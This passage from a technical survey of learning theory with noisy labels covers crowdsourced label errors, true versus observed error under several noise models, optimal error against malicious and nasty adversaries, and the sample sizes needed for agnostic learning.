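These figures are enough to reject random flips. If every image had been equally likely to attract an error and the workers had erred independently, about 44% of the images would have received at least one wrong label. Only 40.21% did, because the errors clustered on the same images. Majority voting also helped less than it would have under those assumptions. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three workers err, which would have happened on at most 8.3% of the images.

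Some of this bunching could come from the classes, since workers often confused trucks with automobiles. Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors also depended on the individual image. They divided the images of each class into five clusters by appearance and recorded how often the workers gave each label in each cluster. They compared the results with simulated noise that had the same average error rates but depended only on the class. The human errors varied much more from cluster to cluster, and a t-test rejected the class-only explanation (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). The test leaves little doubt that the errors depended on the input, but it does not identify which visual features caused them, because the clusters came from a neural network's internal representation of the images.

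An error rate that varies with the input is compatible with bounded noise. The researchers' second dataset, CIFAR-100N, is harder. It has 100 classes with 500 training images each. One worker labelled each image, and 40.20% of the labels were wrong. For streetcars, shrews and pine trees, the most common label was wrong. Workers used the label "streetcar" only about 200 times, so at least 60% of the 500 streetcars received another label. If a designer trains a streetcar filter on these labels, the average flip probability on streetcars is at least 0.6, which violates both bounded noise and Tsybakov noise. Taking a vote among more workers would make errors more frequent wherever the most popular answer is wrong.

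Class-conditional noise, a model Diochnos describes, does permit this. It has one flip probability for positive inputs and another for negative ones, and either may exceed 1/2 as long as their sum is below 1. It does not fit into the sequence of four assumptions, because the target need not be the Bayes classifier. With only two rates, it also cannot represent error rates that vary from image to image within a class.

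A more recent study raises doubts about whether each example has a single correct label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, a benchmark with 1,000 classes that researchers have used since 2012. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, with suggestions from image-recognition models, and could record several objects in one picture. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Roughly 4,150 images should have had a different label, and another 1,886 (3.8% of the whole set) showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all the images had more than one valid label, and the original label was usually the one that matched the search query used to find the picture.

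Here too the errors depended on the input. One image labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, and a non-expert can hardly tell the two snakes apart. Among images with a single valid label, the AI model GPT-5.4 agreed with the new label on 81% of those whose original label was right, but only 46% of those whose original label was wrong. This suggests that the original errors were concentrated on difficult images, although some of the new labels may also be mistaken. In an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the trained annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time.

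An image with no valid label, or with three, has no single correct value f(x) to compare with the recorded label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a growing line of research, in natural language processing and elsewhere, that questions whether every item has one objectively correct label. It also explains that designers of noise-tolerant methods often make the simpler assumption that flips are random or depend only on the class, because the mechanisms behind human errors remain poorly understood.

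A designer can avoid deciding which label is true by defining the target as whichever of two labels people would give more often. The flip probability is then at most 1/2 at every input. This still assumes that near-ties are rare and that the target belongs to C. Collecting many labels for each input would test the first assumption, but relabelling can't establish the second, which depends on C. A learner that predicts this target well could still be wrong about the world, because the target for many of the streetcars in CIFAR-100N would be "not a streetcar".

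## Error on the observed labels and error on the true rule

The agnostic guarantee limits the observed error err(h), measured on the labels as received. If a target f produced the labels before some of them went wrong, the user may care more about the true error,

true(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)].

Diochnos calls the true error "risk" and the observed error the "disagreement rate". When the observed error is opt + ε, the true error can be close to zero or above 2·opt, depending on how the wrong labels arose.

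### What a disagreement costs

Take a single input x whose label differs from f(x) with probability η(x). If h agrees with f at x, h mismatches the label with probability η(x). If h disagrees with f, it mismatches the label whenever the label is correct, which has probability 1 − η(x). A disagreement therefore adds 1 − 2η(x) to the observed error at x. Averaging over the inputs gives

err(h) − err(f) = E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)}],

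where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, derive this identity for Tsybakov noise, but the steps work for any flip probabilities.

Disagreeing with f at a point raises the chance of an observed error there by 0.8 if the flip probability is 0.1, by only 0.1 if it is 0.45, and not at all if it is 1/2. If the flip probability is above 1/2, disagreeing lowers that chance. To infer a small true error from a small excess error, we need to know that most disagreements raise the observed error substantially. Random flips, bounded noise and Tsybakov noise all ensure this, to different degrees. They also make f the best rule in C, so err(f) = opt and the left-hand side is the excess error.

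### Random flips

With random flips, every disagreement costs 1 − 2η, so

err(h) = η + (1 − 2η) · true(h).

A learner with excess error at most ε therefore has true error at most ε/(1 − 2η). With ε = 1% and a noise rate of 10%, this bound is 0.01/0.8 = 1.25%. At a noise rate of 40% it is 5%, and at 49% it is 50%, no better than guessing. But the user chooses ε, and can make the true error as small as desired by making ε small enough. At a 10% noise rate, ε = 0.08% guarantees a true error of at most 0.1%.

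Diochnos, who credits the formula to Angluin and Laird, points out that it implies that the hypothesis with the lower observed error also has the lower true error. This holds even if f lies outside C. In the earlier spam filter example with 100 words, the best halfspace disagreed with the two-word rule on 25% of messages. A learner with excess error 1% then has a true error of at most 26.25%, which is 1.25 points above the best halfspace's.

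The user needs to know η, or an upper bound on it, to make the conversion. If f belongs to C, then opt = η, so the smallest error rate that any hypothesis in C achieves on a large sample is a good estimate of η. Diochnos describes a procedure that tries the upper bounds 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time, and stops when some hypothesis has a sample error clearly below the current bound. If f is outside C, the estimate can be far too high. In the spam example, where opt was 0.3, the estimated noise rate would be 30% instead of 10%, and the user would calculate a true error of at most 0.01/0.4 = 2.5% for a filter that is wrong on at least a quarter of messages.

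### Bounded noise

Under bounded noise, a disagreement costs at least 1 − 2η and at most 1. The equality becomes a pair of inequalities, which Balcan and Haghtalab (2020) give in *Noise in Classification*:

(1 − 2η) · true(h) ≤ err(h) − opt ≤ true(h).

The worst case is the same as for random flips. If no flip probability exceeds 10%, an excess error of exactly 1% means a true error between 1% and 1.25%. The true error shrinks to zero as ε does.

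Under bounded noise, however, a hypothesis with lower error on the observed labels can have higher true error. The teacher in the earlier example makes no errors below the threshold of 0.5 and flips 20% of the labels above it. A learned threshold of 0.488 has a true error and an excess error of 1.2% each, because all its mistakes fall where the labels are clean. A threshold of 0.515 has a higher true error, 1.5%, but its excess error is only 0.6 × 1.5% = 0.9%. With enough data, ERM would choose the second threshold over the first, although the first has the lower true error.

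The upper bound on the true error can also be loose, because it treats every input as if it had the highest flip probability. In the earlier case, the flip probability is 0.4 on 1% of the inputs and zero elsewhere, so for ε = 1% the formula gives a bound of 5%. But being wrong on all the noisy inputs adds only 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% to the excess error, which leaves room for mistakes on at most another 0.8% of the inputs. The true error is therefore at most 1% + 0.8% = 1.8%.

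### Tsybakov noise

Under Tsybakov noise, some disagreements cost almost nothing, but the inputs where this happens are rare. Let p be the true error of h. The inputs with flip probability at least 1/2 − t have total probability at most A·t^(α/(1−α)). Choose t so that this bound equals p/2. At least half of the disagreements then fall on other inputs, where each costs more than 2t. The excess error is therefore at least 2t × p/2 = tp. Substituting t = (p/2A)^((1−α)/α) and solving for p gives

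true(h) ≤ (2A)^(1−α) · ε^α.

*Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov noise* (2021) contains an equivalent inequality. A finer version of the argument, which adds up the contributions from all values of t, replaces the constant (2A)^(1−α) with a smaller one. In the notation used here, Mohri and Zhong (2025) obtain the constant A^(1−α)/(2α)^α in *Beyond Tsybakov*.

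Suppose that the flip probability is 1/2 at the threshold 0.5, falls linearly to zero at a distance of 0.2 on either side, and is zero beyond that. The average flip probability is then 10%, so opt = 0.1, and the Tsybakov condition holds with α = 1/2 and A = 2. For ε = 1%, Mohri and Zhong's constant gives a true error of at most 14%. This bound covers every distribution with the same α and A, and every form of hypothesis. The exact limit for a halfspace in this example is lower. A threshold that is off by z, for z up to 0.2, has an excess error of 2.5z², so an excess error of at most 1% means a true error of at most about 6.3%.

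The true error still tends to zero as ε does, but slowly. To reduce it tenfold, the learner must reduce the excess error a hundredfold. In this example, a true error of 1% requires ε = 0.025%, compared with 0.8% for random flips at the same noise rate. With a smaller α, the same small excess error allows a larger true error. For the flatter flip probability from the previous section, 1/2 − 2(x − 1/2)², which has α = 1/3, an excess error of 1% allows the threshold to be off by almost 0.2.

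### Arbitrary labels

If the labels are arbitrary, there may be no target, and then the true error is undefined. Suppose, however, that some f in C labelled the data and an adversary then changed 10% of the labels, leaving f among the best members of C, so that opt = 0.1. Wherever h disagrees with f, the received label must disagree with one of them. By this triangle inequality,

true(h) ≤ err(h) + err(f) ≤ (opt + ε) + opt = 2·opt + ε.

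For ε = 1%, the bound is 21%.

More data does not remove the 2·opt. Suppose that labels are negative below 0.4 and positive above 0.6, and that a fair coin decides each label in between. The target's threshold could be 0.4, with the adversary having flipped half of the middle labels to negative, or it could be 0.6, with half of them flipped to positive. In both cases the adversary changed 10% of all labels, and the distribution of examples is exactly the same, so a learner cannot tell the cases apart however many examples it sees. Every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 has an observed error of 10%, which is opt. A learner that outputs 0.6 therefore has no excess error, but if the target's threshold was 0.4, its true error is 20%, or 2·opt.

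If the wrong labels make some other member of C fit the observed labels better than f, the true error is at most opt + ε plus the fraction of labels changed. When the teacher mislabelled every input from 0.55 to 0.7, that fraction was 0.15 and opt was 0.05. The best threshold for the observed labels, 0.7, differs from the original threshold, 0.5, on 20% of inputs, which is the sum of opt and the fraction changed.

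The table shows what the same guarantee implies about the true error in the four cases when the noise rate is 10%. The Tsybakov figures are for halfspaces in the example above.

| Assumption | Bound on true error | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | Limit as ε → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | ε/(1 − 2η) | 1.25% | 0.125% | 0 |
| Bounded noise | ε/(1 − 2η) | 1.25% | 0.125% | 0 |
| Tsybakov noise | constant × ε^α | 6.3% | 2% | 0 |
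| Arbitrary labels, with f a best member of C | 2·opt + ε | 21% | 20.1% | 20% |

### Why published guarantees seem to disagree

Papers often use ε, or "error", for both quantities. Under Tsybakov noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues require a true error of at most ε, while Hanneke and colleagues require an excess error of at most ε. With α = 1/2 and A = 2, a learner that must guarantee a true error of 1% using Mohri and Zhong's bound needs an excess error of 0.005%. The requirement on true error is then 200 times stricter than the requirement on excess error, although both papers would write ε = 0.01.

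Results on arbitrary labels can look contradictory for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues also describe an adversary who corrupts a fraction η = opt of a target's labels, but they measure error on the observed labels, where ERM gets close to η. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) measures error against the uncorrupted target, and gives the best achievable error as 2η for deterministic hypotheses and η for hypotheses that may randomise their predictions. Blanc notes that both definitions are in use and that ERM is already optimal when error is measured on the observed labels.

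Some guarantees limit the observed error without ensuring that the learner recovers f, even when the noise is benign. Suppose a learner guarantees 2·opt + ε under random flips with η = 0.1. Its excess error could be as high as 0.1 + ε, so its true error could reach (0.1 + ε)/0.8, which stays above 12.5% however small ε is. Diakonikolas and colleagues reject guarantees with a coefficient on opt above 1 for this reason.

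A guarantee of η + ε under bounded noise has a similar weakness, because η may be well above opt. Diochnos warns that such a guarantee for halfspaces is not the same as a small true error. For the one-sided teacher, η is 0.2 and opt is 0.1, so with ε = 0.01 the excess error may be as much as 0.11, and the conversion bounds the true error only by 0.11/0.6, or about 0.18. This weakness does not arise with random flips, where η equals opt.

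### Which error to use

Observed error is the right measure when the goal is to predict the label itself. In the earlier weather example, the days without rain are recorded correctly, so a forecast of rain on such a day is wrong. The same applies to a company that wants to predict which messages its users will report as spam, including those they report by accident. If users consistently report a harmless newsletter, a filter that predicts those reports is correct.

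True error is the right measure when the goal is to predict a fact that the labels record unreliably. A tumour is present or absent whatever the radiologist wrote down, and a program that reproduces the radiologist's mistakes may harm patients. Likewise, if the company wants to block actual spam, predicting the reports on the newsletter counts as an error.

Testing on more data from the same source measures only the observed error. If the labels are flipped at random at a known rate of 10%, the true error can be calculated from the observed error. A rule that agrees with 89% of the test labels then has a true error of 1.25%, since even a perfect rule would agree with only 90%. If an adversary may have changed any 10% of the labels, a rule that agrees with 90% of them could have a true error anywhere from 0 to 20%. The user then needs some labels from a more reliable source, such as biopsies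 for the tumours. A fairly small number is enough for testing. With 400 randomly chosen, correctly labelled cases, the standard error of an estimated true error near 10% is about 1.5 percentage points.

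## The smallest error reachable when an adversary corrupts the data

When an adversary has changed 10% of the labels, a learner that fits the received labels as well as possible can end up with a true error of 20%. A different learner may do better, by an amount that depends on what the adversary can change, whether the learner knows the input distribution, and whether the hypothesis may be randomized. Throughout, a target f in C supplies the clean labels, errors are true errors, and computing time is unlimited except where an algorithm's running time is discussed.

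### What the adversary may change

Valiant described malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li analysed it in 1993. Examples arrive one at a time. Each is clean with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an adversary supplies any input with any label, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones.

In the nasty noise model, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the whole clean sample, picks the examples to corrupt, and replaces them with anything. Unlike a malicious adversary, it can therefore choose which correct examples the learner never sees. In the original definition, the number of corrupted examples is random and averages ηn. In a nearly identical version, bounded contamination, it is at most ηn.

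The same three researchers defined nasty classification noise, a version in which the adversary can change only the labels. It differs from the agnostic model mainly in timing. An agnostic adversary chooses a corrupted labelling, possibly a random one, before the sample is drawn. This labelling disagrees with f with probability at most η, and the learner receives independent examples with those labels. Under nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the sample before changing any labels, so a learner that withstands it also withstands agnostic noise.

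### The limit for fixed labels

ERM gives an upper bound on the reachable error in each model. The target is wrong on at most about a fraction η of the received sample, so the hypothesis ERM outputs is too. In the worst case, all of that hypothesis's mistakes fall on clean examples. Under malicious noise, clean examples make up 1 − η of the sample, so its error on them is at most η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise, it may also be wrong on every example the adversary removed, which brings the total to 2η.

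No learner can improve on 2η if its hypothesis gives every input a fixed label. The proof for the label-only adversary uses two concepts f₀ and f₁ that disagree on an input x* and agree on some other input. The distribution D gives x* probability 2η and the other input the rest. Whichever concept is the target, the adversary flips a random half of the labels at x*, which is a fraction η of all labels. The labels at x* are then fair coin tosses, so the learner receives data with the same distribution under both targets. Any fixed label for x* is wrong under one of the two targets, and the error is then 2η. If the learner picks the label at random during training, it still picks the wrong one with probability 1/2 or more for at least one target.

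For malicious noise, suppose the point x* has probability η/(1 − η). Clean copies of x* then make up a fraction η of the sample, and the adversary adds an equal number of copies with the opposite label. Any fixed label for x* is wrong under one of the targets, which gives an error of η/(1 − η), or 11.1% when η = 10%.

### What a coin toss gains

A randomized hypothesis can toss a fresh coin each time it predicts the label of x*. It is then wrong there half the time under either target, so its error is η instead of 2η. No hypothesis can guarantee a smaller error in this example, because the errors under f₀ and f₁ always add up to 2η.

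Randomizing improves only the worst-case error. If f₀ and f₁ were equally likely, a fixed label would also have an average error of η, with 0 under one target and 2η under the other. Blanc argues that randomized hypotheses suit the problem anyway, because they amount to stating probabilities, as a weather forecaster does.

The lower bound also depends on one input being very common. In the earlier example of coin-toss labels between 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold 0.5 differs from every possible target on at most 10% of inputs, so a fixed rule already achieves error η. More generally, a randomized hypothesis can toss its coin once for each input and keep the result. Blanc shows that if no input has probability above p, this adds error of order √(p·ln(1/δ)). With a million equally likely inputs and δ = 0.01, that is about 0.2 percentage points, up to a constant factor.

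### The best error in each model

Cesa-Bianchi and four co-authors showed in 1999 that no randomized hypothesis can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. They could approach this limit only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they reached 6/7 of η/(1 − η), and they asked whether one half was possible with a sample of that size. Blanc proved in April 2026 that it is, and also found the optimal error for the other models. The table gives the limits before adding ε, with values for η = 10%. Sample sizes and ERM call counts omit constant and logarithmic factors.

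| Adversary | Best error, fixed labels | Best error, randomized | Examples | ERM calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | η/(2(1 − η)) = 5.6% | d/ε² | 1/ε |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η = 20% | 3η/2 = 15% | d/ε² | 1/ε |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η = 20% | η = 10% | d/ε² | exhaustive search instead |
| Labels only, including agnostic | 2η = 20% | η = 10% | d/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |

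A learner needs far fewer examples if the error is allowed to be a slightly larger multiple of η. For example, it needs only about d/ε examples to reach an error of 1.01η + ε against the label-only adversary.

The value 3η/2 was a surprise, because the best earlier lower and upper bounds were η and 2η. In the lower-bound proof, the adversary hides a common input among rare ones. Suppose η = 10% and the class shatters 1,000 inputs. Inputs A and B each have probability about 10%, and the other 998 share the rest, at about 0.08% each. The adversary removes all the correct examples of B and adds just enough wrongly labelled examples of B to make it look like one of the rare inputs. It uses the rest of its corruption budget to add wrongly labelled copies of A.

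In the received data, A's labels are coin tosses, while every other input has one consistent label. A learner that does not know the input distribution cannot tell which of the 999 other inputs is B. Its best response is to guess A's label by coin toss, which adds 5% error, and to predict the given label everywhere else, which adds 10% because of B, for a total of 15%.

A learner that knows the distribution can detect that B, which should make up 10% of the sample, is almost absent. It can then guess B's label by coin toss as well, which lowers its error to 5% + 5% = 10%. About d/ε⁴ clean unlabelled inputs are enough to replace full knowledge of the distribution. Clean unlabelled data can therefore lower the best achievable error, even when the labelled sample is unlimited.

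### How to find a good hypothesis

Blanc's proofs follow a three-step method, which is easiest to see for malicious noise. Let h(x), between −1 and 1, be the average prediction at x, so that the hypothesis predicts +1 with probability (1 + h(x))/2. If the clean examples were marked, the learner could fit those. They are not, so it considers every candidate target c in C and determines what would follow if c were the true one.

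The first step is to define a loss for each candidate:

ℓ(c, h) = average of c(x)y·(2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y over the received sample.

On an example where c agrees with the label, the expression equals four times the probability that the hypothesis h mispredicts that label, and on any other example it equals −2 regardless of h. So ℓ(c, h) ≤ 0 means that the fraction of examples where c agrees with the label but h mispredicts it is at most half the fraction where c disagrees with the label.

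Suppose this holds for every c, and so for the target f. At most about a fraction η of the sample disagrees with f, so mistakes on clean examples make up at most η/2 of the sample. Clean examples are 1 − η of the sample, so the error is at most η/(2(1 − η)). Under nasty noise, the hypothesis may also be wrong on all the removed examples, which raises the bound to η/2 + η = 3η/2. The same algorithm is therefore optimal for both adversaries when the input distribution is unknown.

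The second step is to show that some h satisfies all these conditions at once. Von Neumann's minimax theorem turns the question into a game. If the learner has a good reply to every probability distribution over candidates, then a single randomized hypothesis is good against every candidate. Given such a distribution, let t be the average of c(x) at an input. Substituting into the loss shows that a reply g(t) works if

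2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

Both bounds have slope 2 at t = 0, so the reply must amplify a narrow majority. Blanc draws candidates from the distribution and takes the majority vote of seven with probability 16/19 and the answer of a single candidate with probability 3/19. If 60% of the candidates output +1, the hypothesis outputs +1 about 69% of the time. A vote of five would not amplify the majority enough. With votes of seven, the hypothesis still has a VC dimension proportional to d, so performance on the sample carries over to new inputs.

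The third step uses ERM to search for h. For the current h, the candidate with the largest loss is the member of C that best fits a reweighted sample, in which each example (x, y) has weight 2 − h(x)y. An example that h always gets wrong counts three times as much as one it always gets right. The algorithm adds this candidate to its mixture, recomputes h from the new average votes, and repeats. It stops after about 1/ε rounds, when no candidate has a loss above ε.

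For the label-only adversary, the condition now requires the average of c(x)(y − h(x)) to be close to zero or negative for every c, so the hypothesis doesn't disagree with any candidate much more often than the received labels do. Since the labels disagree with f at most a fraction η of the time, the hypothesis disagrees with f at most about η of the time. Researchers in algorithmic fairness already called this condition multiaccuracy. If C includes the membership rules of certain groups and their negations, the condition forces the average prediction in each group to match the average label. The votes now need about 1/ε² candidates instead of seven, so the sample grows to d/ε⁴.

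### Why mixing members of the class is not enough

With fixed labels, ERM is optimal and proper. A proper learner's natural randomized counterpart, which draws a member of C at random for each prediction, cannot reach the optimal errors.

Let C consist of the rules that label exactly one of ten equally likely inputs positive. Its VC dimension is 1. An agnostic adversary with η = 10% labels everything negative, so the data are the same whichever input is truly positive. Any mixture of rules in C gives at least one rule a weight of 10% or less. If that rule is the true one, the mixture picks a wrong rule at least 90% of the time, and each wrong rule mislabels two of the ten inputs. The mixture's error is therefore at least 0.9 × 20% = 18%. The rule that labels everything negative mislabels only one input, for an error of 10%. This rule is outside C, but it is the majority vote of any three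 different members of C.

No single algorithm is optimal against both malicious and agnostic adversaries. Suppose 20% of a sample consists of one input labeled positive, and another 10% consists of the same input labeled negative. These data fit a malicious adversary with η = 10%, who added all the negative examples of a positive input. To reach the optimal error of 5.6%, the hypothesis must then predict "positive" on this input at least 3/4 of the time. The data also fit an agnostic adversary with η = 20%, who flipped two-thirds of the labels of a negative input. To reach the optimal 20%, the hypothesis must then predict "positive" at most 2/3 of the time. A user who does not know which adversary they face can choose the malicious-noise algorithm, whose error under agnostic noise is at most 3η/2 + ε, better than the 2η of hypotheses that give each input a fixed label.

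### Reaching η efficiently when the input distribution is known

For nasty noise with a known input distribution, Blanc proved that exhaustive search can find a hypothesis with error η + ε, but left open whether ERM calls could replace the search. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, September 2026) answered this question.

Both papers start from the observation that no hypothesis can be close to every candidate target. If C contains a rule and its opposite, a hypothesis close to one is far from the other. The learner should therefore allow a larger error for candidates that the data make implausible. Let η(c) be a lower bound on the fraction of the sample the adversary must have corrupted if c were the target. The loss of a hypothesis h is

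L(h) = the largest value, over all c in C, of error(h, c) − η(c),

where error(h, c) is the probability that h and c disagree under the clean input distribution. If L(h) is at most ε, then the error against the true target f is at most η(f) + ε. The adversary corrupted only a fraction η, so the error is at most about η + ε.

Klivans and colleagues call η(c) a corruption certificate. It combines two signs of tampering, labels that disagree with c and regions that occur too often. For a region F of inputs, compute

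Pr[c(x) ≠ y or x is in F] in the sample − Pr[x is in F] under D.

In a large clean sample labelled by c, no label disagrees with c and F occurs about as often as it should, so the difference is close to zero. Replacing one example changes the count by at most one, so any excess must come from corruption. In the example with A and B, A should make up 10% of the sample but makes up 20%. If F is A alone, the difference shows that at least 10% of the examples are corrupt, whichever candidate is the target. The certificate η(c) is the largest difference over a suitable family of regions. In the algorithm, F is random and includes only inputs where c agrees with the current majority of candidates, and it includes them more often when the majority is larger.

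The algorithm keeps a mixture of candidates. In each round, its hypothesis is a majority vote of candidates drawn from the mixture. A lemma of Blanc's implies that the error of this vote exceeds the certificate by at most about ε, averaged over the mixture. The excess could still be large for the true target, so the algorithm uses one ERM call to find a candidate whose excess has been high in the rounds so far, and shifts the mixture towards it.

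This is a standard procedure in online optimization. It guarantees that, over many rounds, no fixed candidate's average excess can be much larger than the mixture's average. This includes f, even though the algorithm never identifies which candidate f is. For each prediction, the final hypothesis picks a round at random and uses that round's vote, which gives an error of at most η + ε.

The algorithm needs about d/ε² corrupted labelled examples and d/ε⁴ clean unlabelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors. The number of rounds is of order 1/ε⁴. The proof uses (300/ε)⁴ rounds, which means 81 trillion ERM calls for ε = 0.1. The result shows that polynomial time is enough when ERM is available, but the algorithm as stated is far from practical. ERM is computationally hard for halfspaces, although Klivans and colleagues also use polynomial approximation to avoid ERM for some known distributions,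 including the Gaussian.

### Does it help the adversary to see the sample?

An oblivious adversary chooses a corrupted distribution before sampling, while an adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. Agnostic noise is oblivious, and nasty classification noise is its adaptive counterpart. Malicious noise lies in between, since the adversary knows only the earlier examples when corrupting each one.

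Some algorithms withstand only oblivious adversaries. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that checks whether the number of 1s in a series of coin tosses is divisible by 100. An adaptive adversary can control the answer by changing a few tosses, but an oblivious one has almost no influence on it. The paper proves that statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, do not have this weakness. For other algorithms, it proposes drawing a larger sample, letting the adversary corrupt it, and running the algorithm on a random subset. It shows that this works when the adversary can only add examples, which covers malicious noise.

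*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) proves that subsampling works for all the standard kinds of corruption. The proof compares the adaptive adversary with an oblivious one who chooses a strategy at random. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. After seeing the sample, an adaptive adversary can turn it into all heads or all tails, whichever needs fewer changes. No single oblivious strategy produces such data, but a random choice between "always heads" and "always tails" does. In general, after subsampling, an adaptive adversary's data look almost the same as those of some randomly chosen oblivious strategy. At least one of the possible strategies must do at least as much harm as the average, so an algorithm that withstands every oblivious strategy also withstands the adaptive adversary.

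If the original algorithm uses n examples, the new one draws on the order of n⁴(ln k)²/ε⁴ examples, where k is the number of forms the adversary can give to a single example and ε is the allowed change in the probability of any outcome. When only binary labels can change, k is 2, so a learner for agnostic noise can be converted into one for nasty classification noise with a sample size that doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. For n = 1,000, k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the new algorithm draws about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples, before the constant factor. Blanc and Valiant also show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable in general.

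### Malicious against nasty noise

With unlimited computing time, the smallest achievable errors under malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a small constant factor, unless η is close to 1/2. For efficient algorithms, how they compare depends on whether the learner must handle every input distribution.

If the learner must work for every input distribution, the two kinds of noise are equivalent in the sense that an efficient learner for one yields an efficient learner for the other. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* proves that an efficient malicious-noise learner with error τ gives an efficient nasty-noise learner with error about τ(1 − η) + η at the same noise rate. A nasty adversary adds examples, as a malicious one does, but also removes some. Removing examples has the same effect as changing the input distribution, which a distribution-free learner can handle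 by definition. The extra η covers possible mistakes on the removed part. Substituting the optimal τ = η/(2(1 − η)) gives exactly 3η/2, so Blanc's results show that this loss is unavoidable.

For a fixed distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then an efficient algorithm can learn some classes to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy on those classes under nasty noise at rate η/1000.

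In these classes, the labels on one part of the inputs spell out a codeword, with many inputs repeating each bit. The codeword determines a secret key, and the labels on the remaining inputs look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can add contradictory examples but cannot remove correct ones, so the learner sees both labels for a corrupted bit and can treat that bit as erased. With the code, the learner can list the few codewords that fit the surviving bits and test each on the remaining data. A nasty adversary can replace the correct examples, and so flip bits without being detected. Because the codewords contain few 1s, the adversary needs only a small budget to turn every 1 into a 0, which makes all the codewords look the same.

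The gap is much smaller for malicious-noise learners that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding both (x, +1) and (x, −1) to the sample never changes their output. Against such a learner, a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using two corruptions for each replacement, one to cancel a correct example and one to add a false one. An efficient learner of this type that tolerates malicious noise at rate η therefore yields an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2.

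### Poisoning aimed at one prediction

All of these errors are averages over new inputs. An adversary who cares about a single prediction, such as how a filter treats one message, can concentrate all the corruptions on examples of that input. If d inputs are equally likely, corrupting a fraction η of all examples can corrupt a fraction dη of those at one input.

In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an adversary who sees the sample and the test example before corrupting anything. Earlier work had shown that the best achievable error is of order dη when the clean labels come from a member of C. For arbitrary labels, they prove that the best excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and η = 0.01%, dη is 1% and √(dη) is 10%.

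Randomness matters even more here than in the average case, because with arbitrary labels an adversary can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 1 with very little poisoning. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this with a learner that picks a member of C at random, giving much higher probability to members that make fewer mistakes on the sample, so changing a few examples barely affects the choice. They also show how to keep the same guarantee when the adversary can see the learner's random bits in advance.

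## How many examples a guarantee of opt + ε needs

For a class of VC dimension d, a learner needs on the order of d/ε examples when labels are clean and d/ε² when they are arbitrary, not counting any extra examples that an efficient algorithm may need. The increase comes from inputs whose two possible labels are almost equally likely, because a learner has to see such an input many times to find out which label is more common.

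### Rare inputs and nearly fair coins

With clean labels, the difficulty is that some inputs are rare. Take d + 1 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, as halfspaces in d dimensions can for suitable points. One input is always negative and has probability 1 − 4ε. The other d inputs share the remaining 4ε equally, and each has a label set by a fair coin toss, as in the no-free-lunch proof. A hypothesis with error at most ε must get at least three-quarters of these d labels right. Half of the learner's guesses about unseen inputs will be right, so it must see about half of the d inputs. That takes about 0.17·d/ε examples, or 1,700 for d = 100 and ε = 0.01.

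With arbitrary labels, the d inputs can be common and still hard to learn. Let p be their total probability, split equally among them. For each input, a coin toss again decides whether the more common label is positive or negative, and that label appears with probability 1/2 + γ. The best rule in the class predicts the more common label everywhere, so opt = p(1/2 − γ). Predicting the other label at one input adds 2γ·p/d to the observed error, so a learner that gets a quarter of the d inputs wrong has an excess error of pγ/2.

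If γ is small, p is about 2·opt, and this excess error equals ε when γ is about ε/opt. In m labels from one input, the share of positives varies by about 1/(2√m) by chance, so detecting a bias of γ takes a number of labels of order 1/γ². A sample of n examples contains each input about np/d times. Setting this equal to 1/γ² gives

n = d/(pγ²) ≈ d·opt/(2ε²).

For any fixed value of opt, this grows like d/ε². With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and opt = 0.3, the exact values are p = 0.64 and γ ≈ 0.031. A majority vote over 116 labels of one input is then still wrong about a quarter of the time, so the learner needs about 18,000 examples instead of 1,700. The noisy inputs are 16 times as common as the rare ones were, but the learner needs more than a hundred labels for each instead of one.

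Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, use these constructions in a proof that covers every learner by counting bits of information. To get three-quarters of d coin tosses right, a learner must extract about 0.19 bits per toss from the sample. A clean example supplies at most 4ε bits, because it rarely contains one of the d inputs. When the noisy inputs make up the whole distribution, an example supplies about 12ε² bits, because its label is almost random. For ε = 0.01, the two figures are 0.04 and 0.0012 bits.

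### Why a sample of that order is enough

ERM achieves opt + ε once every rule's error on the sample is within ε/2 of its observed error. For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a larger gap to 2e^(−nε²/2). Adding this up over a finite class shows that

n = 2·ln(2|C|/δ)/ε²

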